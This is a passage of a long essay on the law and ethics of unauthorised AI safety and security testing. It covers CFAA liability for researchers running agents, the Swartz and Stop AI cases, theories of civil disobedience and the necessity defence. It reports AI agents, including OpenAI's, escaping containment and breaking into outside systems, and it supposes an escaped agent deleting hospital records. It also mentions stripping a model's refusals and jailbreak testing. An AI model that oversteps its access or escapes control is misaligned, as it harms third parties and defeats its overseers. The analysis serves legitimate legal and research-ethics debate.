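Most of these measures target large companies, so their effect on independent researchers mostly has to be inferred. *Amazon v. Perplexity* probably helps researchers who build tools for volunteers. NYU's Ad Observer extension, like Perplexity's Assistant, worked in the user's own browser, so its makers could now argue with more confidence that they never accessed Facebook's computers.

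Groups that defend such research supported Perplexity. The Knight Institute, which had represented the NYU researchers, joined the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

The decision is less reassuring for a researcher who uses an agent herself, because she is the user. If a platform has sent her a cease-and-desist letter and she tells an agent to log in anyway, she cannot blame the agent or its developer. If she asks it to test her own website and it accesses someone else's, she did not intend that access and probably commits no CFAA offence today, though the Hawley and Murphy bill could change this.

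| Rule | State of mind required | Researcher most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, obtaining information | Intentional access | One who sends an agent into a system she knows is closed to her |
| California Penal Code, section 502 | Knowing access, or knowingly causing it | One who lets an agent continue after seeing it enter a stranger's system |
| Hawley and Murphy bill, operators | Knowledge that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking | One who reruns an agent that has already broken out and caused damage |
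| Hawley and Murphy bill, developers | Knew or should have known that the agent could hack, without reasonable safeguards | One who removes a model's refusals in order to measure its abilities |

The rule for developers is the most worrying for researchers. Suppose a doctoral student downloads a model's weights, trains it to stop refusing dangerous requests and connects it to tools so that she can measure how well it hacks. She may now count as a developer, depending on how the bill defines the term. She knows that the agent may be able to hack, because that is what she is studying. OpenAI can afford two independent sets of network controls and staff to watch for alerts, but she may have only one rented server. A court could consider her resources when deciding which safeguards were reasonable, but she would not know its decision until after something had gone wrong.

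The Justice Department's charging policy on good-faith research would not clearly protect the researcher either if her agent escapes from her server and enters a hospital's. The policy is better suited to researchers who deliberately test someone else's system, whereas she never chose to test the hospital's, and the break-in was not meant to improve its security.

Some liability for independent researchers would be fair. A hospital suffers the same harm from a break-in whether the agent came from OpenAI or a student, and models with downloadable weights are now good enough at hacking for a small project to cause serious damage. A student who cannot contain such an agent should use a machine with no internet connection, or not run the test.

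Congress could still avoid deterring careful researchers by limiting criminal liability to people who ran an agent knowing that it was likely to enter other computers, and leaving ordinary carelessness to civil claims. It could also protect researchers who isolate their agents, stop a test at the first sign of escape and promptly tell the owner of any computer the agent has entered.

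## Civil disobedience and security research compared

Activists sometimes break the law on purpose and say so. Some people who test systems without permission describe themselves in similar terms, but most security researchers deny that they are breaking the law. OpenAI and the other developers whose agents broke into outside systems did not intend the break-ins.

### Aaron Swartz

Aaron Swartz was a programmer who helped develop the RSS web feed format as a teenager and later co-owned Reddit. In 2008 he signed the *Guerilla Open Access Manifesto*, which urged people with access to academic journals to copy and share them "in the grand tradition of civil disobedience".

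Between September 2010 and January 2011, Aaron Swartz downloaded about 4.8 million articles from JSTOR, a non-profit digital library that universities pay to use. He used the network of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which let visitors read JSTOR as guests, and registered his laptop under a false name. When JSTOR and MIT blocked the laptop, he changed the addresses that identified it, and he eventually left it in a basement wiring closet, plugged directly into the network. At one point JSTOR cut off all of MIT for several days, including the university's own researchers. Police arrested him on 6 January 2011.

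JSTOR settled with Swartz after he handed over the files and said it did not want to take the matter further, but federal prosecutors continued. In July 2011 they announced four felony charges with a combined maximum of 35 years in prison, and in September 2012 they raised the number of charges to 13, two for wire fraud and 11 under the CFAA. They offered to recommend about six months in prison if he pleaded guilty to all 13. Swartz refused, and his lawyers prepared for a trial in the spring of 2013. He died by suicide on 11 January 2013, aged 26, and prosecutors dropped the charges three days later.

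MIT asked Hal Abelson, one of its computer science professors, to lead a review of its conduct. His panel reported in July 2013 that MIT had not asked for a prosecution or pressed for a punishment. But it criticised the university for treating the case as a dispute between other people, without considering who Swartz was or how poorly drafted the CFAA is. MIT's silence may have mattered, because MIT ran the network and the CFAA charges depended on whether Swartz had permission to use it as he did.

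Swartz's plans for the articles remain uncertain. Prosecutors said he planned to release them on file-sharing sites. His defenders pointed out that he had earlier analysed more than 400,000 law review articles to study who funded legal research, and might have planned a similar project. If so, he resembles the academics who scrape websites for data. If he meant to release the articles, he was acting on his manifesto, although he hid his face behind a bicycle helmet when he returned to the closet, and he pleaded not guilty.

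Orin Kerr, the law professor who proposed the authentication gate test, argued after Swartz's death that the charges were a fair reading of existing law, though he thought the CFAA made it far too easy to turn a minor offence into a felony. He also thought Swartz had hoped to make copyright in the articles unenforceable, which is different from persuading people to change the law. Members of Congress proposed "Aaron's Law" in 2013 to stop prosecutors from treating a breach of terms of service as a CFAA crime. The bill never passed, but *Van Buren* later gave researchers part of the protection it offered.

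### Stop AI

Stop AI is a small group based near San Francisco that demands a permanent international ban on developing AI, which it believes will probably lead to human extinction. On Saturday 22 February 2025, when OpenAI's offices were closed, its members put a steel chain through the door handles of the company's headquarters, locked it and sat down in front. KQED reported that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder, used a bullhorn to invite others to join "this act of civil disobedience". According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the protesters that they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused.

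The defendants admitted what they had done. They planned to argue necessity, a defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm, as Stop AI had announced it would do over its blockades in 2024. They also hoped to question Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, under oath, and a member of their legal team served him with a subpoena on stage. A judge cancelled the subpoena in December 2025. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of the defendants, said on the day she was due in court, "I'm willing to accept the consequences" (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*).

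Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at a San Francisco college for over 40 years, was the first member to stand trial in the city. Her jury heard from Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, but in June 2026 it convicted her of all four misdemeanours, including trespass and unlawful assembly. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), an Israeli news report, says the jurors did not think her fear of AI justified breaking the law. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* adds that the judge later dismissed one count, interfering with a business, over free speech concerns. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

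She began her sentence on 14 August. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) described her as the first person believed to have gone to jail for protesting against AI. Her imprisonment seems to have won the group more attention than the trial did. Gazetteer SF was the only outlet to respond to the group's emailed invitation to a press conference before the trial, whereas news organisations in Britain and Israel covered her imprisonment.

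### Rawls, Brownlee and Delmas

John Rawls's classic account of civil disobedience, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), defines it as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually meant to change a law or government policy. Rawls was writing about a mostly just, democratic society, where a protester can appeal to the majority's sense of justice. The protester therefore acts openly and gives fair notice. She also accepts the legal consequences, to show that she is sincere and still respects the law as a whole. A British protester made the same argument in court, according to The Canary, accepting "all consequences" and saying that the action came from "a deep respect for the law".

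Rawls held that an act can meet this definition and still be wrong. He thought disobedience was justified only against a substantial and clear injustice, and normally only after legal appeals to the majority had failed. He also thought that if many groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they should coordinate, because the law might break down if they all acted at once.

Kaufmyn fits the definition well. The justification is harder to apply to her, because Rawls was mainly concerned with violations of equal liberty and fair opportunity, and a disputed risk of extinction is neither. Swartz fits the definition poorly, at least until his arrest, because he acted in secret and tried not to get caught.

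Kimberley Brownlee's *Conscience and Conviction* (2012) is more accommodating. Brownlee regards civil disobedience as a deliberate breach of law that communicates a sincere conviction, within limits set by respect for other people. On her view, a protester can act secretly and explain herself soon afterwards, because advance notice would let the authorities prevent the act. This suits unauthorised testing, since a company that knew about a test in advance could close the tester's account or adjust the model to behave better during the test.

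Brownlee also separates accepting the risk of punishment from deserving it. Someone who would never take a risk for a belief may not hold it very seriously. But Brownlee argues that people have a moral right to civil disobedience, and that the state should therefore not punish them for it. On her view, a researcher who openly breaks a rule and then seeks acquittal can still be sincere. Rawls did not say that every protester deserves punishment either, but he gave much more weight to the willingness to accept it.

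Candice Delmas objects to stretching the concept so far. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018) she accepts that covert, evasive or even violent acts are uncivil, but argues that some are justified. People who helped slaves escape through the Underground Railroad had to act in secret, and few people think less of them for avoiding arrest. She also argues that the ordinary reasons for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, can sometimes create a duty to break it.

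Delmas describes Swartz better than Rawls or Brownlee does, but her argument is harder to apply to AI testing. The people who ran the Underground Railroad could see the injustice they were resisting, whereas a researcher who breaks into a system to find out whether it is dangerous does not yet know whether anyone is at risk. If she also stays anonymous, nobody can question her about her reasons or mistakes.

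### How security research differs

A typical security researcher does not see her testing as disobedience. She argues that it was lawful, or that legislators never meant to prohibit it. When she finds a flaw, she tells the owner privately and waits before publishing, because an early announcement would help criminals. If she campaigns at all, she campaigns for a safe harbour or a statutory defence to protect future researchers from punishment.

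| | Rawls's account | Stop AI | Swartz | Typical security researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Public, with fair notice | Blocked the doors in front of reporters | Hid his identity and his laptop | Reports privately, then publishes |
| Position on the law | Admits breaking it | Admitted the acts and claimed necessity | Pleaded not guilty | Denies breaking it, or says it should not apply |
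| Aim | To change a law or policy | A ban on developing AI | Disputed | To get a flaw fixed |
| Punishment | Accepts it | Kaufmyn was willing to go to jail | Refused the plea offer | Seeks protection from it |

Some cases do not fit neatly into the last column. The NYU researchers continued under their own names after Facebook's letter, about as openly as protesters would, but did not concede that they had broken the law. Wilson and Mislove, the academics who planned to create fictitious job seekers, sued the government before they started. Suing first is an alternative to civil disobedience, since the plaintiffs ask a court to decide what the law means before anyone breaks it.

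Calling unauthorised security research civil disobedience may attract public sympathy, but it weakens the legal defences that researchers have spent years trying to obtain. A researcher who announces that she is knowingly breaking the Computer Misuse Act gives the prosecution evidence that she knew her access was unauthorised, which is often the hardest element of the section 1 offence to prove. In the United States, the Justice Department's charging policy protects only people who access a computer *solely* to test or correct a security flaw. If she says she was also protesting against OpenAI's rules, a prosecutor could argue that she had a second purpose and was therefore not covered by the policy.

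Much of AI researchers' unauthorised testing also falls outside civil disobedience, because it breaks a company's terms and not a law. A customer who breaks a contract has not defied a democratic majority, so she needs less justification than someone who commits a crime, even if her act could be called disobedience towards a private authority.

### The argument for unauthorised safety testing

A researcher can try to justify a particular test without settling whether it counts as civil disobedience. Suppose a company bans the researcher who has been testing whether its chatbot will write convincing scam emails. She considers opening another account to finish. Her argument would have four premises:

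1. The risk she is investigating is grave.
2. Lawful routes to the same information are inadequate.
3. The test is proportionate to the risk.
4. She is competent to carry it out and will be accountable for it.

She needs all four premises to be true. If she is 80% confident of each, and they are independent, she should be only about 41% confident that all four are true (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). They are probably not fully independent, but an argument made of plausible steps can still be weaker than it feels. She also needs stronger support for each premise when the rule she would break is more serious. Breaking a contract to send a few more prompts requires much less support than logging in with a stranger's password.

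#### The gravity of the risk

Some activists believe that AI could cause human extinction. Kaufmyn told reporters in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI could wipe out humanity at 20%, according to KQED.

Even if these estimates are right, they do not justify any particular test. Knowing whether one chatbot writes good scam emails would barely change the probability of extinction, so the researcher cannot use the whole of that danger to justify her test. If she could, almost any act would seem worthwhile, including violence. Stop AI faced this problem in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over threats that the authorities believed came from Kirchner. The group said he had assaulted a fellow member and that it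 feared he might get a weapon to use against AI company employees. It still described its own methods as non-violent, and Kirchner said he was no longer part of it.

The researcher can reply that the information is valuable even without any appeal to extinction. Fraud does real harm, millions of people use the chatbot, and the company could fix the problem if it knew how often the model complied. But this reply works only when the danger is specific and there is some evidence for it. A mere suspicion that a model might do something terrible is a reason to investigate, but not yet a reason to break rules that protect other people.

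#### Lawful alternatives

The researcher may be able to proceed lawfully by appealing against the ban, applying to the company's own programme, testing a model with downloadable weights or asking volunteers to share their conversations. Researchers are tempted to treat a slow or inconvenient option as unavailable, as the Zurich team arguably did.

However, a company that decides who may test its product can exclude its most effective critics. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that independent researchers are at a particular disadvantage. Researchers also cannot learn from a downloadable model how often a particular commercial chatbot writes scam emails. The premise is therefore plausible where the company controls the only source of the information and has refused a reasonable request, as Facebook in effect did with the NYU team.

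Rawls would want the researcher to try every normal route, including asking for permission, before disobeying, and so would a judge considering necessity. But asking can increase her legal risk if she is refused and goes ahead anyway. After a clear refusal, she can no longer say that she misunderstood the company's wishes, and under *Power Ventures* her later access looks more like a crime. She should still ask, since the company may say yes or may explain a danger she had overlooked.

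#### Proportionality and the Menlo Report

The *Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, is the best-known attempt to adapt the ethics of medical and psychological research to computer research. It takes three principles from the *Belmont Report* of 1979 and adds a fourth:

- *Respect for persons.* Researchers should obtain informed consent where they can, and consider people whom a study affects even if they are not its subjects.
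- *Beneficence.* They should identify the possible harms and benefits, reduce the harms, and plan how to respond if something goes wrong.
- *Justice.* They should not place the burdens on people who are merely convenient to study while others receive the benefits.
- *Respect for law and public interest.* They should find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and answer for their actions.

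The Menlo Report's fourth principle, Respect for Law and Public Interest, allows researchers to depart from laws that conflict with one another or with the public interest, but they need an ethically defensible justification and must be prepared to take responsibility for their actions. The ACM code takes much the same position on breaking rules.

In the scam email case, these principles would allow a fairly modest study. The researcher could address the emails to an invented person, send none of them, and stop once she had enough replies from the model to estimate how often it complied. Opening another customer's conversations would violate the first principle, because that customer has not agreed to this and gains little from her reading them.

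An anonymous researcher tested these limits in 2012 with a project called the Internet Census. He found he could log in to hundreds of thousands of routers and other devices with default passwords, or no password at all. He installed a small program on about 420,000 of these devices, used them to scan the whole internet, and published the results for anyone to use. He took some care, such as making the program run at low priority and disappear when a device restarted. The data was useful, and it showed how badly manufacturers had secured their products.

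He had still used 420,000 strangers' devices without asking, and his precautions could not guarantee that no device would fail. He also did not need so many to show that default passwords were a problem. In 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could scan the public internet from a single computer in under 45 minutes without logging in to anyone's device. The anonymous researcher could argue that ZMap did not exist when he started, but its release so soon afterwards suggests that a person convinced that only an intrusive method will work may not have thought of a better one.

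Harm to bystanders can also make an otherwise harmless act disproportionate. Swartz did not destroy JSTOR's articles, but his downloading led JSTOR to cut off access for thousands of uninvolved people at MIT. A researcher whose automated prompts slowed a chatbot for paying customers would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

#### Competence and accountability

People tend to overrate their own competence, and an unauthorised tester has usually asked nobody to check theirs. Robert Morris badly misjudged how fast his worm would spread. OpenAI failed to contain its agents. The California Attorney General alleges that the company had promised strict control and constant oversight of its experimental tests.

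The researcher can answer this objection by limiting what she does. Typing prompts into a chatbot requires far less skill than containing an agent that can write exploits, and a mistake affects fewer people. She can also ask a colleague with no stake in the project to review the plan, and an ethics board to approve it. The board's approval is a weaker safeguard if the board lacks relevant information, as the Zurich experiment showed.

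Accountability is harder to reconcile with the search for legal protection. A critic might ask how a researcher who demands immunity in advance is accountable. The best answer, which borrows from Brownlee, is that accountability requires her to identify herself, keep records, explain her decisions and repair any harm, but not to go to prison. A safe harbour can make these duties conditions of protection. The Internet Census included an explanation but was published anonymously, so the owners of the 420,000 devices had nobody to complain to.

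### The unilateralist's curse

Even a competent researcher with good intentions may be the wrong person to decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains why. When several well-meaning people could each take an action that affects everybody, and each acts if they think it would do more good than harm, the decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high.

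Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same way to make a model help with cyberattacks, and publishing it would do more harm than good. If each has only a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the probability that all ten keep quiet is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one publishes. With 30 researchers, that chance rises to 96%.

If the ten instead voted and published only with a majority, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000. Real researchers read the same papers and share the same assumptions, so their errors are not independent and voting would help less than this. To vote, they would also have to know about one another. Bostrom and his co-authors therefore suggest several ways to reduce the danger, including discussing the decision with others who could take it, deferring to an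 institution, and being more reluctant to act alone than one's own estimate would justify. Rawls's demand that groups coordinate their disobedience has a similar effect, though his concern was the stability of the law.

The curse also applies when any one researcher can veto publication. Suppose publication would do good and each of ten researchers has a 90% chance of recognising this. All ten would agree only 35% of the time, so the public would usually never hear about a problem it needed to know about. An AI company that can forbid testing of its own product holds this kind of veto, and its interests make an honest mistake more likely. The argument therefore supports consulting others before acting, but not leaving the decision to the company.

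It also applies much more strongly to publishing than to most testing. A researcher who wrongly decides to send a chatbot another hundred prompts wastes some computing time, but if she publishes a working attack, nobody can take it back, even if the other nine saw the danger. Releasing a capable agent onto the internet is also irreversible, so a researcher who wants to do either should first look for people who disagree with her.

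### Lost trust

On forums where AI safety researchers debate strategy, people often object to rule-breaking because it destroys trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, made an early version of the argument in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He thought evolution had made people good at convincing themselves that breaking a rule to their own advantage would benefit everyone. Someone who knows this should distrust that conclusion even when she can find no error in the reasoning. A researcher whose career depends on a striking result has good reason to heed this warning.

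The argument became more urgent in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that also funds much AI safety work. A jury later convicted him of fraud. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that fraud to benefit the movement was unacceptable. He argued that even people who judge actions by their consequences should commit in advance to rules against fraud, because others cannot rely on someone who reconsiders honesty case by case.

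Applied to testing, the argument is that AI safety researchers depend on cooperation. Developers give some of them early access to models, governments ask their advice, and companies read their reports. If a few researchers break into systems for the good of humanity, a security team may treat the next unexpected email from an AI safety researcher as a threat. A researcher who breaks the rule gets the result herself but shares the loss of trust with the whole field, so she is likely to give that loss too little weight.

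This is a good reason not to deceive people or enter their computers, but a weaker reason not to openly break a term that exists mainly to prevent criticism. Researchers who never test a product without the developer's approval may lose the public's trust, even if they keep the developer's. Fraud is also a poor comparison for a jailbreak that the researcher reports to the company the same day under her own name.

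There is some evidence that disruptive activists do not always damage their allies. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway in November 2022. They reported in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024 that people who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The blockade may have made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. But that finding concerns public opinion about protest. A researcher who needs a developer's cooperation depends on the opinion of a few people at the company, and an intrusion is unlikely to make them more supportive of her colleagues.

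### The necessity defence

A defendant who pleads necessity admits the act and argues that it prevented something worse. The usual examples involve a sudden emergency, such as a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In California, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *People v. Hsiung* (2026), a defendant has to offer evidence of six things:

1. She broke the law to prevent a significant evil.
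2. She had no adequate alternative.
3. She did not create a greater danger than the one she avoided.
4. She believed in good faith that the act was necessary.
5. Her belief was objectively reasonable.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The elements of the defence overlap heavily with the four premises for unauthorised testing, but courts apply them far more strictly than a philosopher would. If evidence for any element is missing, the judge can refuse to let the jury consider the defence.

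In 2018, Wayne Hsiung, a lawyer and animal rights activist, and several hundred others entered a Californian egg farm and removed hens they believed were suffering. He was involved in a similar protest at a duck farm in 2019. He had obtained opinions from a vet and a criminal law professor, and had taken his evidence to the district attorney's office and the sheriff, who did nothing. The trial judge excluded the necessity defence, and a jury convicted him on three counts.

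In April 2026 a California appeals court agreed that Hsiung could not rely on necessity. According to Simpson, in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, the court gave two main reasons. The activists had spent a long time planning and training, so they were not responding to an emergency. There was also no evidence that Hsiung had used a state law that lets private citizens file a complaint of animal cruelty and get officials to act. The court held this against him even though he had visited the authorities, which shows how thoroughly a defendant must exhaust the alternatives.

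Under this ruling, good research practice counts against a necessity defence. A careful tester writes a plan, seeks ethical approval and takes legal advice, often months in advance. Each step makes her work safer but also proves that she was not responding to an emergency. AI risk is a particularly difficult case because it may be grave without being immediate. *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026) reports that one of the lawyers who supported Hsiung argued that continuing cruelty remains an emergency if every lawful route has failed and the police refuse to act. If courts accepted that argument, people worried about a dangerous AI product could use it too, and so could almost anyone convinced that the authorities were ignoring a serious harm.

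Kaufmyn also had to show that her act would have prevented the harm. Even if OpenAI's work does threaten humanity, chaining the doors of an empty office on a Saturday would not have stopped it. The blockade could have helped only by persuading people to stop OpenAI later. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled out the necessity defence in federal cases of indirect civil disobedience, where protesters break a law that is not the target of their protest. It reasoned that such protesters always have a lawful alternative if Congress could address the harm, even when Congress is unlikely to do so.

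An unauthorised test may have a more direct effect than a blockade, because it can reveal a flaw that the company then fixes. But a researcher charged under the CFAA would still face the Supreme Court's warning in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) that judges may not use necessity to override choices Congress has already made. Congress exempted police and intelligence agencies from the CFAA but not researchers, and a prosecutor would argue that leaving them out was such a choice.

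British judges also insist on immediate danger. In the case The Canary reported, the defendant cited people who pulled down houses during the Great Fire of London. The judge accepted that necessity can be a defence, but found the defendant guilty because those people were saving others from an immediate threat. Campaigners have occasionally succeeded with other defences. In 2008 a jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted a power station's chimney and argued that they were protecting property from climate change. Judges have since become less willing to let juries hear such arguments. Before the trial of two students who sprayed paint on an Oxford library, the judge ruled out defences based on proportionality and belief in the owner's consent, according to Just Stop Oil (2026). The two received suspended sentences in September 2026.

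The appeals court did, however, reverse two of Hsiung's convictions because the jury should have heard that he honestly, though wrongly, believed necessity made his actions legal. That belief could negate the specific intent those two offences require. It did not affect his third conviction, for refusing to leave the property. The legal opinions that helped show he had planned the protest could therefore also help show that he was sincere, although Simpson warns that an opinion from a lawyer who supports the cause may not convince a jury. California's attorney general complained that "a belief in necessity is now a defense", and both sides asked the state's Supreme Court to review the case.

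This part of the ruling would probably give a researcher little help. It concerns particular offences under California law, whereas the CFAA is a federal statute under which the question is whether she intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. She could believe that her access was justified without believing that the owner had allowed it.

A necessity defence would be most plausible for someone who was not testing anything. Suppose an engineer sees an AI agent deleting records from a hospital's server. He phones the hospital, gets no answer, and logs in to stop the agent, using a password it has posted online. The danger is immediate, he has tried the obvious alternative, and his access prevents the harm directly. If the agent had escaped from his own experiment, logging in might still be right, but he would probably lose the defence because he had helped to cause the emergency.
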